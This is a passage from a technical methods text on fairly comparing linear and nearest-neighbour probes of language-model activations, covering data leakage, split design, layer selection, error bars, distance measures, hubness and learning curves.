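Something like this may have happened in a dispute over brain recordings. Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018), in *Training on the test set?*, reanalysed EEG data from six people who had looked at pictures of 40 kinds of object. Each person saw all the pictures of one kind in a single block. The original split put trials from the same block in both training and test sets, so a classifier could score well by memorising the 240 blocks. On that split, a linear classifier with 28,160 inputs scored 94.0% and k-NN scored 42.9%, where chance was 2.5%.

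When Li and colleagues held out whole blocks, accuracy fell to chance. But each person had seen only one block of each kind, so the training examples of that kind now came from other people. This removed the block confound but also made the task harder. Their other test is more convincing. They recorded new data with the pictures in random order and labelled each trial by its block instead of its picture. Accuracy rose from chance to about the level of the original data, although the blocks were now unrelated to the pictures. *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), a reply, reports inflation of under 10% in its own version of this test, against about 50% for Li and colleagues, and attributes the difference to Li and colleagues' experimental design.

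The same test works for source probes. Each sequence gets a random label, the same at every position, and the whole procedure is rerun. If a probe then beats chance by more than luck would explain, it is recognising individual sequences. *From Behavior to Mechanism*, which had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, reran its full procedure, including the choice of penalty, on 200 shuffles of the labels at each layer.

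### Related sequences

Keeping sequences whole isn't enough if different sequences resemble each other. If both sources continue every prompt, each prompt produces two similar sequences with opposite labels. A random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set, which biases the probes toward the wrong label. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, reports this problem with a linear probe trained on pairs of near-copies, where the text contradicted the expected answer in only one of each pair. With a random split of the rows, accuracy at one layer was 24.4%, far below chance. Keeping each pair on the same side of the split raised it to 56%.

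A k-NN probe with $k=1$ would be hit even harder, because with five folds the misleading twin is in the training set about four times out of five. The careless split that inflates the k-NN score in one design can therefore produce a false negative gap in another. If each prompt goes to only one source, related sequences share a label and the scores rise instead. (In that case the prompt also gives away the source, which no split can fix.)

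Sequences that share a template or are translations of each other must also stay on the same side of the split. *EXAMS* (2020), a collection of school exam questions in many languages, does this for all translations of a question. If sequences 1 and 2 share a prompt, and 2 and 3 share a template, all three belong in the same fold. *Gate AI* merges its groups this way. If the whole dataset uses one template, merging puts every sequence in the same group, and the only remedy is to write more templates.

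Grouping sometimes changes the score very little. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) evaluates error-detecting probes with ordinary folds and with folds that keep all variants of a problem together. Across five models, the two AUCs differed by at most 0.003. Both were nearly perfect, though, so leakage had little room to raise the score.

Short prefixes cause a different problem. After three coin tosses there are only eight possible prefixes, and identical prefixes give identical activations, so nearly every held-out activation has exact copies in the training set, even if all the sequences are independent. These copies can't systematically push accuracy above the ceiling, because the k-NN probe only counts which source produced each prefix more often. But counting works on any activations that differ between prefixes, including those of an untrained network. A high k-NN score at an early position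 is therefore weak evidence of how training has arranged the sources.

One solution is to put all sequences with the same prefix, up to the probed position, in the same fold. Another is to report separate scores for prefixes that do not occur in the training data. A search for identical sequences will miss many shared prefixes. *KinyaMed* (2026) keeps phrases together whenever one contains another, because an exact-match check misses the overlap between a short phrase and a longer one that includes it.

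Actual copies, such as duplicated documents or two runs of a generator with the same random seed, are more serious because the label is copied along with the text. Averaging activations over a response can also create duplicates. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a control that compared two models fine-tuned on random parts of the data. The probe should have performed at chance, but its AUC was close to 1 because short or templated responses had produced identical averages. A search for bitwise-identical vectors found the duplicates, and keeping each set in one fold removed the leak. The search takes little enough compute to run before any probing experiment.

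Near-copies are harder to find, but sorting the held-out sequences by similarity to their nearest match in the training text helps. *Refnd* (2026) did this for protein fragments and measured the correlation between predicted and true values. For fragments with no close match in training, a linear model scored 0.448 and a small neural network 0.498. For those with a close match, the scores were 0.631 and 0.729, so the network's lead roughly doubled. If a probe gap appears only among sequences with close matches, it probably comes from how the data was split.

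Accuracy clearly above the ceiling is also a sign of leakage, but a score below the ceiling doesn't show whether there was leakage, because leakage could have raised it, for example from 65% to 80%.

### Pooling positions

Keeping whole sequences in each fold makes it safe to use several positions per sequence, but a single average over those positions is still hard to interpret because the gap can change along the sequence, as the ceiling does. A gap of 6 points in favour of k-NN at early positions and 6 points in favour of the linear probe at late ones would average to zero.

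*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports results by position. The model's next-token accuracy rises from 25% to 77% by the end of the sequence, while the accuracy of a probe for the most recent unclosed bracket stays close to 100%, dipping only to 97.1% at the end. An average over positions would not show that the two move in different directions.

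Pooling positions also gives long sequences more weight than short ones. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by dividing each activation's weight by the number of activations from its story, so every story counts equally in both training and testing. The pooled ceiling must then be computed with the same weights.

### Choosing the layer and the number of neighbours

Every layer tested gives a probe another chance to score well by luck. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compared choosing the layer by its test score with choosing it on separate validation data. Using the test score raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it also changed whether the chosen layer or the output layer scored higher. In Roth's tabular data, picking the best of ten models by test score added 0.040 to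 the AUC. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) measured a smaller bias, of 0.001 to 0.019 depending on the task.

The probe gap is especially vulnerable to selection bias, because picking the layer with the largest gap favours layers where the k-NN probe scored too high by chance and the linear probe too low. The choice of $k$, the number of neighbours, can add to this bias. *A Probabilistic Model Behind Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) evaluates k-NN with $k$ from 1 to 15 and reports the best result alongside a linear probe. Choosing $k$ this way on the test data would make the k-NN score the best of 15 results.

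Nested cross-validation solves this by adding a second set of folds inside the training data. The experimenter tries every layer and setting on these inner folds, picks the best, refits on all the training data and scores the result once on the outer test fold. Di Cicco repeated this over 50 random outer splits, choosing among eight layers and five penalty strengths. Layer 30 came out best in 16 splits and layer 29 in 13, with the rest spread over all six other layers. Their scores were almost identical, so which layer came out best means little. The AUC on the held-out test data was 0.881.

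The inner folds must also keep related sequences together. Otherwise tuning will favour a small $k$, which is good at finding other activations from the same sequence but may do poorly on new sequences.

Both probes should use the same layer, so that the gap describes one set of activations. Choosing the layer with the highest average of the two probes' inner-fold accuracies avoids favouring either probe. A fixed rule also works. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) subtracts the chance level of 0.5 from each layer's validation AUC and takes the earliest layer that reaches 95% of the highest resulting value.

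Textbooks also warn against standardising the data before splitting it. Roth found that this made almost no difference, but the typical dataset in that study had 18 features and about 1,900 rows. Activations can have more dimensions than there are sequences, so it is safer to compute the means and spreads from the training folds alone, as Di Cicco did.

### A worked example

Suppose the test set has 2,000 held-out sequences with one activation each, from two equally common sources. These invented results show how often each probe was right:

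| | k-NN right | k-NN wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear right** | 1,480 | 60 |
| **Linear wrong** | 220 | 240 |

The linear probe is right on 1,540 sequences, or 77%, and the k-NN probe on 1,700, or 85%. The gap is 8 points.

To find its uncertainty, let $d_i$ be 1 if only the k-NN probe gets sequence $i$ right, −1 if only the linear probe does, and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average $\bar d$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference like this as

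$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}.$$

Here the average of $d_i^2$ is $280/2000 = 0.14$, and subtracting $0.08^2$ gives a variance of 0.1336. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.1336/2000} \approx 0.0082$, or about 0.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from 6.4 to 9.6 points. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate test sets would give a standard error of 1.2 points. The paired calculation is more precise because the probes mostly succeed and fail on the same sequences.

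This interval accounts for variation from the choice of test set but not from the choice of training set. Computing a gap for each of five folds and treating the five as independent does not reliably account for both, because the training sets overlap heavily. Roth built 95% intervals for AUC this way, and they contained the true value only 55% of the time. Repeating the experiment with newly generated training sequences better shows how much the probes vary.

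The size of the gap also depends on how much accuracy was available to gain. If chance is 50% and the ceiling is 90%, the share of the attainable gain that a probe recovers is

$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{chance}}.$$

This comes to $27/40 = 67.5\%$ for the linear probe and $35/40 = 87.5\%$ for the k-NN probe. The gap is 20 points on this scale, and its standard error grows to about 2 points. The scaling makes it easier to compare positions or experiments with different ceilings, but it becomes useless when the ceiling is close to chance. With a ceiling of 52%, an error of one point in accuracy becomes an error of 50 points on this scale. For real text, a text classifier can provide only a lower bound on the ceiling, so the calculated shares may be too high.

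### Several activations per sequence

Now suppose that the 2,000 activations come from only 200 sequences, ten from each. If all ten always gave the same result, the test set would contain just 200 independent observations, and the standard error would be 2.6 points instead of 0.8. Real data usually fall somewhere in between. Miller's formula for clustered data adds up the deviations within each sequence $c$ before squaring them:

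$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (d_i - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

For a mathematics test in which each question appears in many languages, grouping the translations raised Miller's standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

The bootstrap serves the same purpose by simulation. The experimenter draws 200 sequences at random with replacement, keeps all ten activations and both probes' results for each sequence drawn, and recomputes the gap. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions, keeping all the paraphrases of a question together. If sequences share prompts, the experimenter should resample groups of sequences with the same prompt.

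In *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026) simulated two equally accurate classifiers on overlapping windows from recordings of many people, using a test that should report a false difference 5% of the time. When the windows overlapped by 75%, treating them as independent raised that rate to 16.9%. When people and recording sessions also varied and the aim was to generalise to new people, the rate was 72.4%, and comparing one average per person reduced it to 5.5%. For source probes, the equivalent of a new person is normally a new sequence from the same generators. A claim about new generators would need many generators, however many sequences each one produced.

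### Comparing many layers

Testing for a gap at each of 24 layers, with a 5% false-positive rate per test, would produce at least one false gap 71% of the time if the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, but some correction for multiple testing is still necessary.

Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of layers, the next smallest by one less, and so on. If an adjusted p-value is lower than the one before it in this order, the method raises it to match. Yen applied this correction across 21 layers when comparing a probe with random directions. It raised the p-value from 0.046 to 0.93 at layer 18 and from 0.001 to 0.03 at layer 28.

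Holm's method doesn't account for the similarity between layers, so it can be stricter than necessary. An experimenter can instead toss a coin for each sequence and, on heads, swap the two probes' results at every layer. If the probes are equally good, the swaps should make no difference on average. The experimenter records the largest gap across all layers, in standard errors, and repeats the process a few thousand times. An observed gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. Yen used a similar test based on shuffled labels. An experimenter who uses nested cross-validation to choose a layer and tests the gap only once doesn't need either correction.

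## Fitting both probes so that the comparison is fair

Even with a clean split, a gap between the probes can come from fitting one of them badly. *Self-labelling via simultaneous clustering and representation learning* (2019) warns that several technical details can change a linear probe's final accuracy. A k-NN probe also has settings to choose: the number of neighbours, the distance measure and the scale of each coordinate. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) nevertheless reports k-NN results alongside linear ones on the grounds that k-NN has no hyperparameters to tune. Its k-NN scores follow the same trends as its linear scores but are lower, which it attributes to k-NN being the weaker method. A study of the gap between the probes needs a better explanation, because poorly chosen settings could also lower the k-NN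 scores.

### Fitting the linear probe

Softmax regression looks for the weights that minimise

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda \sum_j \|w_j\|^2.$$

The first term is the average log loss on the training activations, and the second penalises large weights. If the regularisation strength $\lambda$ is too small, the probe fits chance patterns in the training set. If it is too large, the weights shrink towards zero and the probe can use only the directions in which activations vary most. A reasonable search on the inner folds covers values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^2$ in factors of ten, with the range extended if the best value is at either end.

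The effect of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the features. If a coordinate is −0.01 for one source and +0.01 for the other, the probe needs a weight 100 times larger than it would for −1 and +1, and the penalty on that weight is 10,000 times larger. Standardising puts the coordinates on the same scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training folds.

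Scale also affects whether the optimiser reaches the minimum. *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* (2026) trains its linear probes with a learning rate of 0.1 on raw features from one image dataset and a rate of 10 on features scaled to length one from another. An experimenter who normalised the features but kept the smaller rate might stop far from the best probe. With $\lambda$ above zero the loss has a single minimum, so the experimenter can easily check convergence by training for twice as long and seeing whether the loss or the held-out accuracy changes.

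Without a penalty, there may be no best probe. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) explains that for two classes, the unpenalised fit has a solution only if no hyperplane separates them perfectly. Otherwise, at least one coefficient is infinite, according to *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023). In practice, the weights then keep growing for as long as the optimiser runs, so the resulting probe depends on when it stops.

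### How many labellings a hyperplane can fit

Perfect separation is common because activations have so many dimensions. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for how many of the $2^N$ two-class labelings of $N$ points can be separated by a hyperplane. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometry to Steiner in 1826 for two and three dimensions, and to Schläfli for the general case.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation for hyperplanes through the origin in $m$ dimensions. Let $C(N,m)$ be the number of labellings that such hyperplanes can produce, and add one more point. If some hyperplane that produces a given labelling also passes through the new point, tilting it slightly either way gives the new point either label, so that labelling turns into two. Otherwise it turns into one. Forcing a hyperplane through a particular point uses up one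 dimension, so $C(N,m-1)$ labellings are of the kind that doubles, and

$$C(N+1,m) = C(N,m) + C(N,m-1), \qquad C(N,m) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\binom{N-1}{i}.$$

A probe with a bias does not have to pass through the origin. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover (1964) handles this by appending a constant 1 to every vector, so $m = d+1$. If $N$ is at most $d+1$, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and comes to $2^N$. A hyperplane can therefore split up to $d+1$ points under any labelling, if they are in general position (no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of them).

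For larger $N$, the share of labellings that a hyperplane can fit equals the probability of getting at most $d$ heads in $N-1$ fair coin tosses. With 768 dimensions it falls off sharply:

| Points | Share of random labellings that a hyperplane fits perfectly |
|---|---|
| 769 | 100% |
| 1,400 | over 99.9% |
| 1,500 | 84% |
| 1,538 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 6% |
| 1,700 | under 0.01% |

The halfway point is at two examples per weight, which Cover proposed as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. In *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models*, the position of this threshold depends on the number of dimensions per example and on how strongly the features predict the label. Real signal makes the classes separable at larger training sets than pure noise does, so 100% accuracy on 2,000 training activations would not prove overfitting either. Training accuracy is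 simply no use for judging a probe. (The identical activations that short prefixes produce are not in general position, and no probe can give two labels to the same vector.)

Cover also calculated how often a new point's label is ambiguous, meaning that two hyperplanes both fit the training data perfectly but classify the point differently. For random labels that happen to be separable, his formula implies that in high dimensions nearly every new point is ambiguous until there are two examples per dimension. Beyond that, the ambiguous fraction is about $1/(N/d - 1)$, which is still one point in nine with ten examples per dimension. Cover says the calculation leaves out two things that would help a real classifier: points of one category tend to bunch together, and training tends to put the boundary midway between the categories. Source probes should benefit from both, so the formula probably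 overstates the ambiguity for them, but it shows why a few hundred sequences are too few to trust an unpenalised probe.

### Choosing the number of neighbours

The k-NN probe can fall short for a reason that has nothing to do with how activations are arranged. Suppose the training data are so plentiful that the nearest neighbour of an activation has practically the same source posterior as the activation itself. Each of the two then has label $j$ with probability $p_j$, independently, so they agree with probability

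$$\sum_j p_j^2.$$

If the posterior is 80/20, a 1-NN probe is right $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of the time, while the highest possible accuracy is 80%. Cover and Hart (1967) introduced the general result in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*. *This Week's Citation Classic* (Cover, 1982) summarises it as an error of at most twice the lowest possible one. Devroye (1981) states a slightly tighter version for two classes in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*. If the lowest possible error is $R^*$, the 1-NN error tends to at most $2R^*(1-R^*)$. With $R^* = 0.2$, this bound is 0.32, which equals the 1-NN error in the example.

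More neighbours help because a majority vote is more reliable than a single label. With three neighbours, the vote goes to the more probable source with probability $0.8^3 + 3(0.8^2)(0.2) = 0.896$, so the probe is right with probability $0.896 \times 0.8 + 0.104 \times 0.2 \approx 0.738$.

| $k$ | Vote goes to the more probable source | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 68.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 73.8% |
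| 5 | 94.2% | 76.5% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 78.8% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 79.7% |

On the same activations, a linear probe that reached the ceiling here would show a gap of −12 points against 1-NN and almost none against 15-NN, so the −12-point gap has no geometric meaning.

How much accuracy a small $k$ loses depends on how uncertain the labels are. With a 99/1 posterior, 1-NN still reaches 98.0% accuracy. This may be why *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) found little difference between 3, 10 and 30 neighbours for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, where most images have a clear label. Early in a sequence, when the source is still unclear, the choice of $k$ can matter a lot.

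A very large $k$ causes the opposite problem, because the vote includes activations with quite different posteriors. If $k$ equals the size of the training set, the probe gives every activation the same label. The right value lies in between and grows with the amount of data, so copying one from another paper is risky. *Learning by Sorting* (2023) uses 1, 10 and 20, while *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning of Sound Event Representations* (2020) uses 200. An experimenter can try values from 1 up to about a tenth of the training set on the inner folds, using only odd values if there are two sources, to avoid ties.

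Some published k-NN scores use a rule other than majority vote. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) reports recall at $k$, which counts a success if the right label appears anywhere among the $k$ nearest neighbours. This is reasonable with hundreds of classes, but with two equally common sources, activations that contain no information about the source would score $1 - 2^{-10}$, or 99.9%, at $k = 10$.

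Other papers weight the votes. *Contrastive latent representation learning with denoising score matching* uses 20 neighbours with a temperature of 0.07. Under the usual exponential weighting, a neighbour whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times the weight ($e^{0.1/0.07} \approx 4.2$). If the similarities are widely spread, a few neighbours determine the result and the probe behaves as if $k$ were smaller. The temperature therefore needs tuning together with $k$.

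The two probes can easily end up with different inputs, as they do in that paper. On CIFAR-10, its linear probe uses raw features from randomly cropped and flipped training images, while for most methods its k-NN probe uses cosine similarity and clean training images. This is fine for ranking training methods under one protocol, but a difference between the two probes' scores would partly reflect the preprocessing.

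### Euclidean or cosine distance

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. If $u$ and $v$ have length one, then $\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$, so ranking neighbours by cosine gives the same order as scaling every activation to length one and ranking by Euclidean distance. Ignoring length helps if it varies for reasons unrelated to the source, but hurts if it carries information about the source.

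Cosine similarity also depends on where zero is, unlike Euclidean distance. This matters because transformer activations share a large average component. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, found that in most layers of Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, the mean activation was 33% to 44% as long as a typical activation. In a randomly initialised copy, the figure rose from 54% to 78% with depth. Without centring, activations that lean towards the mean get a higher similarity to almost everything, whatever their source. Comparing a trained model with an untrained control on uncentred cosine similarity could therefore partly measure the difference in the size of their shared components.

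Subtracting the mean of all the training activations solves the problem. Subtracting a fixed vector loses no information, and centring a saved copy of the activations doesn't touch the network. The running network does depend on the mean direction. Tuomi shows that removing each activation's component along it during the forward pass made about nine times as many MLP units fire strongly in one layer and damaged the predictions. The mean must be pooled over sources. Tuomi found that the mean for code pointed in a somewhat different direction from the mean for prose (a cosine of 0.76 to 0.84), so with a prose source and a code source, centring each separately would remove part of the signal.

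### A few coordinates can dominate the distances

Some coordinates of the residual stream are far larger than the rest. Tuomi credits the discovery of these outlier dimensions to Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) and Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), and cites a 2024 paper by Sun and colleagues on "massive activations", extremely large values that are stable across inputs. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) found massive activations in LLaMA, GPT-2 and Qwen models. They first appeared in the MLP of the first layer, and residual connections carried most of them forward. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) notes that massive activations remain even when the attention formula is changed to stop models from concentrating attention on a few tokens.

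*Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) shows why this matters for cosine similarity: two vectors that share one very large coordinate become nearly identical as that coordinate grows. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000 in every activation and the other 767 are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Any two activations then have a cosine similarity of about

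$$\frac{1000^2}{1000^2 + 767} \approx 0.999,$$

and the differences that matter are in the fourth decimal place.

A large coordinate that never changes doesn't affect Euclidean distance, because it cancels. But if that coordinate varies by 5%, with a standard deviation of 50, it contributes about 5,000 to the average squared distance, while the other 767 coordinates together contribute about 1,534, so that one coordinate makes up about three quarters of the total.

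Standardising corrects both problems by giving every coordinate mean zero and the same spread. One exception is a coordinate that is huge at only a few token positions. Those positions inflate its standard deviation, so dividing by the standard deviation squeezes the coordinate's normal values together. Tuomi left out the first 16 positions of each document for a related reason, the attention sink at the start of a text. Checking each coordinate's share of the total variance will show whether there is a problem.

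### When all distances are nearly the same

Distances in high dimensions cluster around a single value even when no coordinates dominate. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) illustrate this in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* with 10,000 distances between random Gaussian points. In 300 dimensions, most of the distances are around 25 and none are below 20, whereas in three dimensions some are close to zero. Beyer and colleagues described this concentration of distances in 1999.

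Concentration can make a k-NN probe much less accurate than a linear one. In an example with figures calculated approximately for this case, two equally common sources form round Gaussian clouds in 768 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 4 apart. The best linear boundary lies halfway between the centres and scores 97.7%. Two activations from the same source are typically about 39 apart, and even the nearest of 5,000 training points is about 36 away from a test activation. The average squared distance is 1,536 between activations from the same source and only 16 more between activations from different sources. Random variation easily hides this difference, so a 1-NN probe scores about 69%.

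Cover and Hart's theory guarantees at least 95.5% accuracy here in the limit of infinite data, but 5,000 points are far too few to reach it because the nearest neighbour isn't close. A larger $k$ helps much more. Each neighbour is only slightly more likely than not to share the activation's source, but the majority of 501 neighbours is usually right, so accuracy rises to about 97%.

### Whitening and principal components

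Standardising equalises the spread of the coordinates, but a source direction can be a mixture of many coordinates. Whitening equalises the spread in every direction. If $m$ is the mean of the training activations and their covariance matrix is $\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top$, with the directions of variation in $U$ and their variances in $\Lambda$, then

$$x' = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top (x - m), \qquad \|x' - y'\|^2 = (x-y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-y).$$

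Whitening prevents a few high-variance directions from determining which points are neighbours, but it also shrinks the source direction if that direction has high variance. In the illustration, the distance between the centres raises the variance along the line joining them from 1 to 5, while every other direction stays at 1. Whitening brings it back to 1, which lowers 1-NN accuracy from 69% to about 54% and 501-NN accuracy from 97% to about 80%. The best linear boundary still scores 97.7%, because whitening is an invertible linear map.

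One can instead compute $\Sigma$ from each training activation's deviation from its own source's mean, which leaves the distance between sources out of the covariance. This changes nothing in the illustration, because the clouds are already round. But it uses the training labels, so the k-NN probe no longer tests distances defined without them.

Whitening also needs plenty of data. With at most $d+1$ training points in general position, whitening in the directions they span puts every pair the same distance apart. With somewhat more points, we badly underestimate the smallest variances, and whitening magnifies mostly noise. Adding a small constant to every variance before dividing limits the damage.

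Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the directions with the most variance. In the illustration, the first component is almost exactly the source direction, so reducing 768 dimensions to ten removes most of the irrelevant distance and raises 1-NN accuracy to well above 90%. If the source direction has little variance, PCA discards it and both probes lose accuracy. The number of components is therefore another setting to choose on the inner folds, with keeping all of them as one option.

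### Hub points

Concentration of distances also produces hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of very many other points. When all distances are similar, a point slightly closer than average to the centre of the data is also slightly closer than average to almost every other point. Each point appears in $k$ other points' neighbour lists on average, but with strong hubness a few appear in hundreds and many in none. A hub in the training set therefore contributes the same label to the predictions for many unrelated activations, and the rest of the training data has less influence.

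Radovanović and colleagues showed in 2010 that hubs are common in many kinds of data, and *GICDM* (2026) found them in several image encoders. In the mildest case, the top 1% of points appeared among the five nearest neighbours of other points more than four times as often as average, and 10% of points never appeared. Without hubness, the top 1% would appear slightly more than twice as often as average.

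Nielsen and colleagues tested five language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 50,000 snippets of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three text collections. They compared the last-layer activations at the final token by Euclidean distance. In Pythia, one of the models, no two snippets from a collection of books were less than 15 apart, and only two of the distances were below 20. All five models had hubs, and in the examples they examined, the hubs were neighbours of texts with unrelated meanings. They did not fit a source probe, so it is unknown how much the hubs would reduce its accuracy.

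They also point out that a language model predicts a token by comparing the context with each token in its vocabulary, rather than measuring Euclidean distances between contexts. They prove that the resulting probabilities don't show this kind of concentration unless they approach a uniform distribution. Hubs among activations are therefore a problem for the experimenter's k-NN probe and aren't evidence that the model confuses the sources.

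To check for hubs, an experimenter can count how often each training point appears as a neighbour of the others. If a few points appear much more often than the rest, local scaling may help. It replaces the distance $D(x,y)$ with $D(x,y)^2/(\sigma_x \sigma_y)$, where $\sigma_x$ is the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th neighbour. This makes a central point less likely to be close to everything. Local scaling is one more setting for the k-NN probe, so it has to improve results on the inner folds to justify its use.

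Tuning the distance makes sense only up to a point, because the claim that nearby activations share a source depends on the distance used, and enough transformations would turn the k-NN probe into another trained classifier. One solution is to report two gaps between the probes. The first uses a distance fixed in advance, such as Euclidean distance on centred activations, and the claim about geometry uses that same distance. For the second, the experimenter uses the inner folds to choose the best preprocessing for each probe from the same short list. If the first gap is large and the second disappears, the first came from scale.

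### Unequal variance and the bias of both probes

*LeJEPA* analyses how the spread of the features affects both kinds of probe. Its linear probe is least squares with a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared weights. With $N$ examples, the penalty multiplies the weight along a direction of variance $v$ by

$$\frac{Nv}{Nv + \lambda}.$$

With $N = 100$, $\lambda = 10$ and two directions with variances 1.9 and 0.1, the probe keeps 95% of the correct weight along the first direction but only 50% along the second. If both variances were 1, which gives the same total, it would keep 91% along each. Without a penalty the bias disappears, but the weights vary more from one training set to another. The total variance of the weights is then proportional to $\sum_k 1/v_k$, which is 10.5 for the unequal pair and 2 for the equal one.

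For the k-NN probe that averages labels within a fixed radius $r_0$, the leading term of the squared bias, averaged over query points, is

$$\frac{r_0^4}{(K+2)^2}\,\tau_g^2\, J(p),$$

where $K$ is the number of dimensions, $\tau_g$ reflects how steeply the label probabilities change across the space, and $J(p)$ reflects how sharply the density of points changes. The bias comes from lopsided neighbourhoods. If the data are denser on one side of an activation, most of its neighbours lie on that side, and their average label is the right answer for a point further in that direction. For a given total variance, *LeJEPA* proves that $J(p)$ is smallest when the features follow a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction.

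The theorem does not by itself justify whitening here, because it applies to features that have to serve any future task, and source identity is a single known task. In the two-direction example, a source that lies along the high-variance direction benefits from unequal variances, since the probe keeps 95% of its weight instead of 91%. The k-NN formula assumes a small radius, and in the 768-dimensional illustration a radius below 36 would usually contain no training points. Both results also concern errors in a predicted value, which don't always change the classification. If the true posterior for a source is 0.9, a biased estimate of 0.7 still leads to the right choice.

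### Learning curves

More training data reduces most of these problems, so the most informative check is to refit both probes on training sets of increasing size. The experimenter keeps the test set fixed, draws nested subsets of whole training sequences (500, 1,000, 2,000 and so on), and chooses $\lambda$, $k$ and the preprocessing again at each size. Repeating this with several random draws shows how much the curves of test performance vary. These curves should be plotted against the number of training sequences, not the number of activations, because activations from the same sequence are not independent.

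For the two Gaussian clouds, the approximate accuracies are as follows. The linear probe here assigns each activation to the nearest source mean.

| Training sequences | Linear | 1-NN | k-NN with $k$ at 10% of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 96% | 66% | 88% |
| 5,000 | 98% | 69% | 97% |
| 50,000 | 98% | 72% | 98% |

With a suitable $k$, the negative gap closes as the data grow. An experimenter with only 500 sequences might have concluded that distance partly follows something other than the source, when more examples would have closed the gap. With $k$ fixed at 1, a hundred times more data raises accuracy by only six points, so the curve looks almost flat even though its limit is at least 95.5%. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence of a lasting gap unless the experimenter has also tried larger values of $k$.

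A positive gap can also disappear with more data. When there are fewer training sequences than dimensions, a poorly regularised linear probe can score 100% on the training set and do badly on the test set, while the k-NN probe already does well on tight clusters. If the linear probe's accuracy is still climbing at the largest training size, the gap reflects the shortage of data more than the shape of the boundaries. With synthetic sources, the remedy is to generate more sequences until both accuracy curves level off. With found text, that may be impossible, and the best option is to publish the curves and the gap at each size.

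## When the nearest-neighbour probe does better

Sometimes the k-NN probe is still more accurate than the linear probe after a clean split, careful tuning of both probes and enough data for both accuracy curves to level off. No probe can beat the accuracy ceiling on average, so the linear probe must then fall short of the ceiling by at least the difference between the two probes' accuracies. This holds even for real text, where nobody can calculate the ceiling.

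If the nearest-neighbour probe's advantage over the linear probe persists, the sources also cannot each form a single tight, well-separated cluster, because the nearest-centroid rule is linear and would classify such clusters perfectly. At least one source must therefore occupy several separate clusters, or have a curved or interleaved boundary with another source.

### Two sources in four clusters

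The standard example is exclusive-or, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose every text has a byline naming one of two authors, A or B, and half the bylines are false. At some layer, one coordinate of the activation is $x_1 = 1$ if the byline names A and −1 if it names B. Another is $x_2 = 1$ if the writing style fits the byline and −1 if it doesn't. Author A wrote the texts at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and author B wrote the texts at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

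If the four clusters are tight and equally common, an activation's nearest neighbours all come from its own cluster, and the k-NN probe scores 100%. No linear probe can match that, because its score $w \cdot x + b$ would have to be positive for both of A's clusters and negative for both of B's. Adding the scores of either source's two clusters cancels the coordinates and leaves $2b$, so $b$ would have to be both positive and negative. The best a linear boundary can do is separate one cluster from the other three, as the line $x_1 + x_2 = 1$ does with (1, 1), which classifies three of the four clusters correctly, or 75%.

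Logistic regression doesn't find that line, and scores only 50%. With $y = 1$ for A and $y = -1$ for B, it minimises

$$L(w,b) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)}\big)\big].$$

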